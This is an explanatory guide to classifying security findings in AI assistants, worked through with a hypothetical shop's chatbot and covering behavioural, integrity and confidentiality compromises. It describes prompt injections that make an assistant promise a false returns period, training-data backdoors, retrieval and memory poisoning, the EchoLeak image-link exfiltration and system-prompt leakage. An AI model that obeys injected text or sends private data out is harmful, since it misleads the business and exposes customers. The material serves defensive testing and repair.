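The companies come closest to recognising behavioural compromise when an attacker's text harms somebody else. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click something. It rates input perturbation the same way, because the ratings depend on the result. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a real case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an "AI command injection" could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker. Google's qualifying examples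 include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

OpenAI puts such attacks in its *safety* programme, which accepts reports of risks that may not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, although staff can move a report to the security programme. Microsoft would call a similar attack a vulnerability and might give it the highest rating. A tester who relied on the label alone could think the companies disagree about the danger, when they may disagree only about which team should handle it.

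Bug bounty programmes are much less likely to reward an attack that only changes what a model tells the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for an injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Microsoft gives content problems, such as false or hateful text, no severity rating and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation. Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its main programme to infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to a separate address. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its general safety programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections. Excluding prompt injections seems to contradict the door example, unless Google means injections that affect only the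 content of a reply.

These exclusions have practical reasons. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same bug. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make it impossible to fix them all. Even a good report can be hard to reproduce, because staff who don't get the same answer can't tell whether the report is wrong or the model misbehaves only once in a hundred attempts. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds that Google's safety teams need details such as the model version and the user's context, which its in-product feedback form captures. It also says that the remedy is long-term training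 across the whole model.

These arguments are good reasons not to pay a bounty for every jailbreak, but they don't show that jailbreaks are harmless or have nothing to do with security. Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers have consistently asked it to accept more of them. The companies also make exceptions when the possible harm is large enough. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts, if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic says it is concerned that jailbreaks could have more significant consequences as models become more capable. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

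Reports about AI products can be as useful as other bug reports. Google received more than 140 in the first year of its programme, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across its wider programme. But jailbreaks were out of scope, so the figure doesn't measure how useful jailbreak reports would have been.

The shop's strongest reason to use its own criteria is that its problem differs from Google's. The developer of a general model has to consider every subject anyone might raise, while the shop can name a few things its assistant must get right. A requirement such as "returns advice agrees with our policy" is narrow enough to test and, with some changes to the software, to protect. When the developer rejects a bounty report, it is declining to handle the problem under that programme, but the shop may still have to deal with it.

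### Whether the definition is too wide

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of their definition. This is a problem for a scheme with five classes, because if every successful attack violates some operational objective, all five findings from the shop could be behavioural. The paper's examples of behavioural failure include disclosing private information, modifying memory without authorisation and running a prohibited tool, which elsewhere in the scheme would be confidentiality, integrity and agency compromises.

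The definition determines whether an attack on the model's behaviour has produced a finding, and the sorting rule determines its class. Suppose an injected sentence makes the assistant reveal a stranger's address. The attack meets the definition's four conditions, so it belongs in the report, and the finding is classed as a confidentiality compromise because the address was disclosed. Behavioural compromise covers failures in what the system tells people, recommends or decides, where the attacker has not taken control of the infrastructure, altered stored data, obtained restricted information or caused an unauthorised action.

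This makes behavioural compromise partly a class for findings that don't fit the other four, which is a weakness. False advice about returns and a missed security alert have little in common as harms, but they have similar repairs. In both cases the owner can limit what the model decides alone, or check its output against a more reliable source.

The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it leaves out attacks that haven't induced any AI-governed behaviour, such as copying the shop's order database or altering a help article that no customer has asked about yet. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that conventional cases remain covered because control of a resource can induce behaviour "or state changes", but their formal definition doesn't include state changes. A tester should therefore keep the conventional criteria for penetration alongside the new one.

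An owner could also make the class too wide by writing vague objectives. If the shop declared that its assistant must always be helpful, almost any poor answer that a customer provoked would count as a penetration. For this reason, the authors reject objectives as general as "the model should be reliable". The shop could instead write a testable objective, such as "The assistant must not state a returns period longer than the one in the current policy."

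### Working through F2

The tester starts with that objective and a threat model in which the attacker is anyone who can open the chat window. The attacker can type messages but has no staff account and can't edit the help articles or the system prompt. The current policy allows 30 days.

The tester's message pretends to quote a new staff notice that extends the returns period to a year, then asks whether a kettle bought last spring can go back. The tester sends it in 50 new chats, and in seven of them the assistant confirms that the customer has a year. The tester also asks about the kettle in another 50 new chats without the false notice. If the assistant gives the right period every time, the notice looks like the cause, and the tester has an influence path as well as a violated objective.

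Before choosing a class, the tester has to rule out other explanations. The tester should check the orchestration log to confirm that retrieval supplied the current returns article, since an outdated one could have misled the model. The stored prompt and the articles should be unchanged after the test, and the assistant should behave normally in a new chat without the message. If so, the customer has changed nothing that the shop stores. No private data got out and the assistant didn't issue a refund, so F2 is a behavioural compromise. It is also a confirmed penetration, because the message worked on the live configuration with access that every customer has.

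The victim in F2 is the shop, since the person who sent the message knows that the notice is false. A dishonest customer could save the reply and use it to demand a late refund, and the shop would have to dispute what its own assistant said. The tester hasn't shown that any staff member would pay the refund or that the message affects other customers' chats. If the same false notice worked from a product review that the assistant reads, other customers could get the wrong advice too. The tester should try that separately, because it has a different influence path and probably more serious consequences.

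Most of the developers' programmes would reject F2. It concerns inaccurate content in the attacker's own session, which Microsoft's bounty rules exclude, and its 14 per cent success rate is far below the 50 per cent OpenAI requires for reports of hijacked agents. That threshold determines which reports OpenAI accepts, and does not mean a shop can ignore an attack that works one time in seven.

The finding might read: "Anyone who can use the chat window can get the assistant to promise a returns period longer than the shop's policy allows. The attack succeeded in 7 of 50 trials." The report should include the exact message and the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test.

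Blocking messages that claim to quote staff notices is a weak repair, because the next customer can claim to have spoken to the manager. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against treating a filter for one malicious phrase as a reduction in risk, and recommend controls at several points between the attacker's input and the final harm. For F2, the best of these controls is probably to stop the model from writing the returns period itself. Ordinary code can recognise questions about returns, insert the current policy text and check the finished reply for any other returns period. The shop can also tell its staff to check unusual promises against the policy before they pay.

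After the repair, the tester should resend the original message, along with reworded versions of it and ordinary questions about returns. The reworded versions test whether the repair blocks more than the original sentence. The ordinary questions are needed because an assistant that refused to discuss returns would pass the attack test but be no use to customers.

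## Integrity compromise: altered data, models, memory and workflows

When a customer tricks a shop's AI assistant into promising a year for returns, the false promise appears only in that chat. If someone changes the shop's returns article to allow a year, the assistant may mislead everyone who asks until somebody corrects the article. The change is an integrity compromise if that person had no right to make it. Computer scientists developed two models of which changes a system should allow long before anyone built an assistant that reads public text and writes to business records.

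### Biba's levels of trust

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, gives each piece of data an integrity level based on the damage that tampering could do, and each program a level based on how far the Air Force trusted its user. One example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many routine programs read it, but military planners would depend on it in an emergency, so almost everyone may read it and very few may change it. The shop's returns article needs the same access rules.

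Biba's strict policy has two main rules. If *i(s)* is the integrity level of a program and *i(o)* the integrity level of some data, the program may write to the data only if *i(o) ≤ i(s)*, and may read the data only if *i(s) ≤ i(o)*. The write rule stops a less trusted program from directly altering more trusted data. The read rule stops a trusted program from reading less trusted data and copying it into more trusted data. Together, the rules prevent information from moving from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs pass it along.

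Suppose customers' messages are at level 1, help articles at level 2 and order records at level 3. The assistant must be at level 1 to read messages and at level 3 to write to order records. No single level permits both, so the strict policy forbids an assistant that does both. Biba also described three looser policies, which would treat such an assistant differently.

| Policy | What happens when the assistant reads a customer's message | Result for the shop |
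|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | An assistant trusted with order records may not read it | The assistant can't serve customers |
| Low-water mark | The assistant's level falls to that of the message | It can reply, but can no longer change order records |
| Ring | The assistant keeps its level | It can change records, but has to check the message itself |
| Corruption audit | The system notes the lowest level of anything the assistant has read, and passes that mark to every record it changes | The system blocks nothing, but the shop can trace which records the message may have affected |

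The ring policy is a poor fit for a language model, which can't reliably tell a customer's data from an instruction. Recent work on agents favours something closer to the low-water mark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's model so that an agent that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-integrity action. Ordinary code outside the language model has to enforce this restriction.

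Biba thought the low-water mark had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program's integrity level could only fall, so the program might lock itself out of data it needed, and only a restart could fix this. A chat assistant is easy to restart, since each new chat can begin at the full level. But if the assistant carries over notes from earlier chats, the new chat has to inherit the level of those notes. Otherwise, it would be rated at the full level while still using lower-level data.

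All of this depends on correct labels. *RTBAS* (2025), a defence that attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to an agent's messages, assumes that developers supply the labels, which it acknowledges is an open problem. Integrity levels also don't guarantee that information is true. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* point out that a program can introduce bad information without reading any, whereas it can only leak a secret it has read. An assistant that reads only approved articles may still invent a delivery date and save it to an order.

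### Clark and Wilson's approved transactions

David Clark and David Wilson modelled their security scheme on commercial bookkeeping in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). People change important records only by running approved procedures, each of which takes the records from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records. The scheme also separates duties, so the employee who orders goods doesn't approve the payment, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure writes to a log that nobody can erase, and separate checks confirm that the records still agree with one another.

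A procedure may accept untrusted input only if it either turns that input into a valid record or rejects it, whatever the input contains. The shop can therefore let its assistant read customers' messages and request refunds, as long as it treats those requests as untrusted. Ordinary code would check the order number, the price and the deadline, and a person or rule with authority over refunds would approve the payment.

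This suits the shop better than Biba's strict policy, but it works best for records with a definite form. Code can check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of a kettle, but not whether a note reading "handle broke on first use" is true.

### Training data

Outsiders can write to training data more easily than to almost any other part of an AI system. Developers gather much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page may contribute. Companies also *fine-tune* existing models, which means training them further on the company's own examples. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on old support chats, its customers would have written about half of the text.

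An attacker may use this access to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which is impractical for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

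They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Training text increased in proportion to model size, so the largest models received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

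To measure this, they compared the models' *perplexity*, a score for how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

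The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and a backdoor that writes subtly insecure code might need more examples. They didn't test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) takes the gibberish result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. *AI Integrity* also reports a case outside the laboratory. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly put text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and the text later let users get past the model's safety rules.

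Developers can filter the data and record where it came from, but finding 250 poisoned documents in a collection that large is difficult. Deleting them after training doesn't fix a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to return to a version from before the poisoning or retrain on clean data. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data may remove only some backdoors.

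### Model weights

The *weights* are the file of parameters that training produces. Few people can alter them directly: the developer's engineers, anyone with write access to the model registry, and whoever runs the site where a company downloads an open model. Altering the approved file is an integrity compromise, and the alteration lasts until someone replaces the file. Pointing the registry at a different model is a control-plane compromise.

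An owner can use a *hash* to detect changes made to a model after its approval. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one parameter does. If the hash of the running model doesn't match that of the approved version, someone has changed the file or loaded another one. The owner can then restore the approved copy, which takes far less effort than cleaning training data. A matching hash doesn't rule out changes made before approval. A shop that uses a model through a supplier's online service can't calculate the hash and has to rely on the supplier.

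Testing a model's answers catches some alterations. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most sabotage. Subversion is harder to catch because the attacker can leave the model's performance intact. They also consider models that scheme for an attacker without any trigger, but judge that current models aren't capable enough to do this.

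### Retrieval indexes and persistent memory

A retrieval index is a searchable copy of a collection of documents, usually split into short passages. The shop's editors can write to it, and so can anyone whose text the indexing program collects, such as customers who post reviews or suppliers who publish product pages. *Corpus poisoning* means planting malicious documents in such a collection.

To mislead the model, a planted document must first rank highly enough for the system to retrieve it. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes how one attack, PoisonedRAG, builds each passage from one part that gets it retrieved and another that steers the answer. A high ranking can also do damage by itself. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) warns that a document resembling the user's question can push genuine evidence out of the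 few passages the model reads. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss this, because the document may not contain any.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests a form of corpus poisoning designed to look natural. The researchers generated one malicious document for each of 3,452 target questions and added them to collections of different sizes. Ten people with experience in language research also judged 600 documents, 150 of them genuine and the rest from three kinds of attack. They flagged 14.7 per cent of the SilentRetrieval documents, against 56.7 per cent of those from PoisonedRAG. The sample was too small to prove that people can't tell SilentRetrieval documents from genuine ones, but an editor who skims new articles would probably miss many of them.

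The attack became less effective as the collection grew and more genuine documents competed for each question. A shop with only a few hundred articles would get little of this protection, though it could more easily check them by hand. The study gave the attacker a separate document for every question, far more than one dishonest reviewer would normally get.

The way a system processes documents also affects how well poisoning works. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that existing attacks degrade severely when the system splits documents into passages and then reorders the search results with another model. It also presents an adapted attack that does substantially better under those conditions. A tester should therefore attack the shop's real pipeline, since a simplified copy could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is.

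Memory is harder to protect because the assistant writes to it during normal work. Much research on memory poisoning assumes that the attacker can reach the memory store or has the user's credentials. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attackers impractical and studies another route, in which an agent reads corrupted text through a tool and saves it. The paper cites earlier work on agents that searched the web and stored instructions from malicious pages.

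*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory. It finds that agents that save and recall more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing prompt-injection defences don't cover memory poisoning. A filter that checks each message for an attack on the current task may well pass a harmless-looking sentence that, once saved, causes trouble weeks later.

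Microsoft (2026) found that companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, meant to make a visitor's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but did not measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed its recommendations because of it.

A poisoned article stays in the index until someone removes it, and a poisoned note stays in memory until it expires or someone deletes it. Both are easier to find if the system records who or what wrote each entry. Even after someone corrects the article, the index holds the old copy until the indexing program runs again. The owner of a poisoned memory should also look for later notes that the assistant based on the false one. To prevent new cases, Microsoft recommends requiring outside validation of every memory update, limiting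 which components can reach the memory, and controlling the format of what they store there.

### Workflow state

Workflow state records how far a piece of work has got, such as whether a ticket is open or a manager has approved a refund. Employees, the assistant and automatic programs may all write to it. Sometimes they share one account, and the log then can't show which of them made a change.

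If an attacker changes a refund's status from "awaiting approval" to "approved", the payment program reads the new status and pays, as its developers intended. Restoring the correct status doesn't recover the money, even if the false one lasted only a few seconds. If an AI assistant makes the payment itself through an unauthorised tool call, the finding may also be an agency compromise.

The shop can compare each status with the events that should have led to it. Scanning the text for anything suspicious won't help, since "approved" is one of the most common words in the system. Instead, the shop can check that every approved refund has a logged decision by someone entitled to approve it, the kind of consistency check that Clark and Wilson had in mind. If that decision is missing, the shop should restore the last valid state and then trace everything that other programs did while the invalid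 status was in place.

### What remains after the session

To tell integrity compromise from behavioural compromise, the tester can use the check from F2 and end the session to see what remains. They compare the stored articles, memory, model files and statuses with a copy from before the attack, then start a new chat from another account without the attacker's text. If an unauthorised change is still there, the finding is an integrity compromise.

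The comparison needs some judgement. A transcript of the false returns promise also survives the chat, but it accurately records what the assistant wrote, so it is not an integrity compromise. An attacker who alters an article and restores it an hour later has still compromised its integrity, because the alteration would have stayed if the attacker had not reversed it. Many lasting changes are legitimate, such as an editor's spelling correction, so the tester always has to establish who was entitled to make the change.

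Biba's report defines integrity more broadly, as the guarantee that a system will perform as its creator intended. That definition would also cover false advice about returns. The integrity class used here covers only improper modification, which Biba's report treats as the form an integrity threat takes.

A poisoned document that nobody has retrieved yet is an integrity compromise if the attacker had no right to add it, so the tester must check the stored data as well as the assistant's answers. If a shop lets anyone post product reviews and the attacker posts the text as one, the shop has authorised that change to its data, even though it didn't foresee the content. Until the review makes the shop's assistant violate an objective, the tester has found a weakness in what the shop lets the assistant read, but not a compromise.

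Another hard case begins when an attacker induces the assistant to give a false answer. An employee believes it and pastes it into a customer's record, where it stays for months. This fits what Biba called an indirect threat, in which someone sabotages data by getting a trusted party to use bad information. But the employee had authority over the record, like the analyst who closed an alert on false information, so the compromise is behavioural and the false record is its consequence. The label matters less here than correcting the record, which fixing the assistant will not do. If the assistant had saved the attacker's false claim as shop policy without an employee vouching for it, integrity compromise would be the better class, because the attacker had no authority to write shop policy.

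A secretly altered model that behaves normally in tests is an integrity compromise too, because the altered file remains whether or not anyone has used the trigger. Such a change is hard to detect. Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models still behaved normally, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase may see nothing wrong. A mismatched hash or a record of an unauthorised training run would support a finding even if nobody had seen the model misbehave. If the tester has neither and the model passes every test, there is no finding to report, though the result doesn't prove the model is clean.

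Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Under this definition, a hidden change that the developer's own managers ordered would also violate integrity, even though the developer would consider it authorised. A shop that bought the model because of its published description could reasonably disagree with the developer, and it can settle the question in advance by including "the model matches its supplier's description" among the properties it means to preserve.

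### Working through F3

In F3, the tester uses a warehouse staff account at the shop. Under the shop's written policy, these accounts may read help articles, but only three editors may change them. The website hides the "edit" button from warehouse staff, but the tester suspects that the server doesn't check who is saving. They copy the request an editor's browser sends and submit it from the warehouse account.

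With the shop's permission, the tester adds a harmless sentence to an article about gift wrapping, including an invented word that appears nowhere else. They reload the article from another account to confirm that the server saved it. The assistant's copy of the article is separate, so they then search the index for the word. Once the word appears there, they have shown that the change reached the data the assistant answers from. As with F1, one successful attempt is enough. Finally, they restore the article, wait for the indexing program to run and confirm that the word has gone from the index.

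The tester can establish F3 without asking the assistant anything. If the shop wants to know how a false article would affect customers, the tester can change the returns period on a separate copy of the system and repeatedly ask the assistant about returns, as for F2. A low success rate in that test wouldn't weaken F3, because the warehouse account can still rewrite the article.

The finding might read: "A warehouse account with read-only rights can change published help articles, and the changes reach the assistant's index." The evidence should include the policy on who may edit, the account's role, the request, the article and index entry before and after the change, and proof that the tester restored both. Calling this "prompt injection" would send it to the wrong team, because the invented word contained no instruction and a better filter on the assistant's input would not stop warehouse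 staff from editing the article.

The team that runs the help site should make the server check each account's role before it saves anything. It could also require a second editor to approve changes to articles about money, in line with Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. This would help if someone used an editor's stolen password, because the account would still pass the role check. The team should then search the edit history for earlier changes by accounts without editing rights, correct them and rebuild the index. If it finds any, the next step, based on Biba's corruption audit, is to list the tickets and notes that the assistant wrote after reading the altered articles.

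After the repair, the tester should send the same request from the same account and check that the server refuses it. They should also try any other way of changing an article, such as a bulk import or a mobile app, because developers sometimes add the check to one route and forget the rest. Finally, they should confirm that an editor can still publish a correction.

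## Confidentiality compromise: leakage through retrieval, prompts and logs

The warehouse account in F3 could read every help article, which was harmless because the shop publishes them. The customer who placed an order may read its record, and so may the employee who answers her question about it, but if another customer reads the same record, its confidentiality is compromised. To recognise a confidentiality compromise, a tester therefore has to look beyond the text itself and name the information, the person who received it and the rule that excludes that person.

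Whether an employee may see a record can depend on their purpose as well as their job title. They may open an order to answer a ticket but not to find out where a neighbour lives. Few companies write such rules down for every kind of record, so the tester should ask before the test who may see what. The answer matters more here than in the other classes because the shop can't undo a leak. It can restore an altered article or replace a leaked password, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.

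These leaks fall under sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second, behind prompt injection, in OWASP's new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, released the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti, a security company, says sensitive information disclosure was the only entry on which OWASP's vote among practitioners fully agreed with its data on real incidents.

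### Retrieval that can read more than the user

The shop's retrieval code has to find orders for every customer, so it probably connects to the order database through a service account that can read all of them. Suppose a customer called Ben asks whether his kettle has been sent. The code searches under the service account without identifying Ben to the database, which returns the orders that best match the question, including one that belongs to another customer, Anna. The orchestration adds Anna's order to the model's input, and the model summarises it for Ben.

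The access check has to happen before the text enters the model's input. Once Anna's order is in the input for Ben's conversation, the only remaining safeguard is the model, which will sometimes reveal the order even when instructed to keep orders private. The code should take Ben's identity from his login, because he could type any name into a message, and should retrieve only his orders from the database.

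SC Media describes an agent that passes its prompt-injection tests but returns classified files to unauthorised users. Testers miss this fault because they don't check whether the search returns only files that each user is allowed to see. The article recommends asking questions that cross each access boundary and confirming that the query itself excludes the forbidden documents. It also advises checking the identity and permission system first, because a filter can't correct permissions that are already wrong.

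If Anna's order enters the model's input but the reply doesn't mention it, the access check has failed, but nobody has yet received anything they shouldn't have. The tester should report a weakness rather than a compromise, which requires a recipient. Before settling for the lesser finding, the tester should ask a follow-up question, because Ben could easily ask one too.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider benefit from an employee's legitimate access. A filter on each user's access would not have stopped the attack. Copilot's permission model already limited users to their own files, according to the Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

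*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an attacker who can email an organisation's staff but has no account there and can't use Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about work and retrieval fetches the email alongside internal documents, the instructions lead Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private details written into the image's web address. The employee's software then tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee might notice a broken image at most.

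Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history, the emails and files Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the repair in May. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. CISA's assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists no exploitation. EchoLeak was therefore a finding with a working demonstration, and there is no sign that it became an incident. Its CVSS score is 9.3 in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and 7.5 in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

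This is a confidentiality compromise because the organisation lost control over who read its documents, although the technique was indirect prompt injection. Ravia concludes that the result was a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but the attack he describes alters no stored data. A security team that took the phrase literally might start by looking for changed files.

Willison (2025) saw similar attacks on a dozen products and identified three conditions behind them: the system can read private data, it reads text from an attacker, and it can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops this kind of leak. The shop's assistant needs order records and customers' messages to do its job, so its ability to send data out is the easiest condition to remove. For example, the shop can stop the chat window from loading images and links from other websites.

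Microsoft's repairs reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. Reddy and Gujral point out that this restores a boundary but makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant emails. Another information-disclosure flaw in Copilot became public in October 2025, according to stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), so an owner can't assume that one repair prevents every leak.

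### System prompts, earlier turns and attached files

The model's input also contains text that didn't come from retrieval, and the model may repeat any of it. Reddy and Gujral trace the term *prompt leaking* to Perez and Ribeiro, who used it in 2022 for attacks that extract hidden instructions or data from the prompt.

Earlier turns are usually revealed only to the person who wrote them, which harms nobody, but they can leak when other people join the conversation. Suppose a manager attaches a spreadsheet of salaries to a chat with the shop's internal assistant, asks for the average, and later invites two colleagues into the chat. The colleagues may have no right to open the spreadsheet, but they can ask the assistant what is in it. A programming error that attaches one customer's saved turns to another customer's session would have a similar effect.

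System prompts leak often enough that people collect them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* cites public collections of leaked prompts and a text presented as the system prompt of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode. Readers can't easily tell whether a given text is genuine, because a model asked for its instructions may make some up.

Suppose a customer persuades the shop's assistant to print its whole system prompt, which contains instructions to be polite, discuss only kitchen goods and keep replies short. OWASP holds that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. On this view, the risk lies in any sensitive material the prompt contains or any protection that depends on it, rather than in the disclosure itself. OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds. The shop's prompt contains nothing sensitive,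 so the tester can note the disclosure without calling it a compromise.

A company might reasonably object that its prompt took months to write and that a competitor could copy it. If the company had decided before the test that only staff may read the prompt, the disclosure would be a confidentiality compromise under the definition used here. OWASP's argument still suggests that the prompt will be very hard to keep secret.

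The result also changes if the prompt contains a database password. The lost information is then the password, and the shop has to replace it and store the new one somewhere the model can't read. OWASP gives a less obvious example, a bank whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit helps an attacker a little, but it would be more serious if only the model enforced it. The tester should check whether ordinary code also enforces the limit and record that result separately.

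OWASP's 2026 list replaces system prompt leakage with a broader category, *hidden context exposure*, according to Akamai. The change seems sensible, since an attached spreadsheet can hold far more private information than a system prompt about tone.

### Logs and caches

An assistant's logs often include a *trace* of each exchange, with the complete input, every tool result and the reply. The trace may then go to an outside monitoring service, and parts of it to an analytics database. Suppose a customer, Anna, asks a shop's assistant to look up her order. Only Anna and the support team are allowed to open the order, but every developer with access to the traces can read a copy. If Anna asks the shop to delete her data, it may delete the order but leave the copy in the trace.

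In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a database of logs belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. Wiz reports finding it within minutes. One table held more than a million entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats in plain text, secret keys for authenticating programs, and details of DeepSeek's internal services. The leak came from copying private chats into a store with weaker protection, so nobody had to trick the chatbot to read them.

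Wiz writes that the database also allowed full control over database operations, but that Wiz researchers ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. Their evidence supports a confidentiality finding. An intruder might also have deleted logs or used one of the keys to take over another service, but Wiz didn't demonstrate either. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

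The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classes the case as an incident, on the grounds that exposing users' data is itself a direct harm. One could dispute this if only the researchers ever read the logs, but that would be hard to prove for a database with no password.

Caches are easier to overlook because people don't think of them as records. A *semantic cache* avoids running the model when a new question means nearly the same as an old one. It turns each question into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the new embedding *a* with a stored one *b* by their cosine similarity, *a·b / (|a||b|)*, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets the stored answer.

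Suppose Anna asks "Where is my parcel?" and the cache stores an answer that contains her address. Ben then asks "Where's my package?" The questions mean almost the same thing, so Ben gets Anna's answer. Even a perfect filter on the order search wouldn't help, because Ben's question never triggers a search. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, points out that a cache which does this is working as designed. Its author thinks that most teams introduce semantic caching to save money and never ask their security reviewers to check it. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, 2026) reports that Azure, AWS and Alibaba Cloud have adopted semantic caching.

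NVISO reports a cache isolation failure, CVE-2026-89032, in LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway. Cache isolation should keep answers stored for one user or application from reaching another. NVISO shows with proof-of-concept attacks that such failures can expose sensitive data and lead to malicious responses or tool calls. Of these effects, only the data exposure is a confidentiality compromise. If an attacker plants a false answer for the cache to give to other people, that is an integrity compromise.

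Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59308* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. Version 2.0.0 separated cached answers by a shortened hash of the system prompt. Shorter hashes have fewer possible values, so unrelated applications could end up with the same hash and share answers. If a program kept only 16 bits, there would be 65,536 possible values, and about 300 different prompts would give an even chance that two of them matched. Even a full hash wouldn't protect Anna from Ben, because the shop gives every customer's chat the same system prompt. The shop needs a separate cache for each customer, or a rule that it never caches answers built from private records.

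Model providers also use *prompt caches*, which store part of the model's calculation for a piece of text and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. An unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same opening text, although the cache doesn't return anyone's answer. *CacheProbe* warns that many implementations are open to such timing attacks. Learning that the text was sent may be enough to breach confidentiality if it names a patient or a planned takeover.

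### Training data and model weights

A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. If the shop fine-tuned its assistant on old support chats, a customer might receive a line from another customer's complaint. No access check at query time can prevent this, because the weights don't record whose chat each sentence came from. *Membership inference* is a more limited attack that establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. The shop's best protection is to remove personal details before training.

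The weights can leak too. Someone may copy the file, or query the model enough to train an imitation on its answers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research that treats such extraction, along with inference attacks, as a threat to confidentiality. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so a matching hash doesn't rule it out. OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry in its 2025 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but theft still breaches confidentiality if the developer meant to keep the weights private. If the shop rents its model from a supplier, the loss falls mainly on the supplier.

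### Invented records and combined facts

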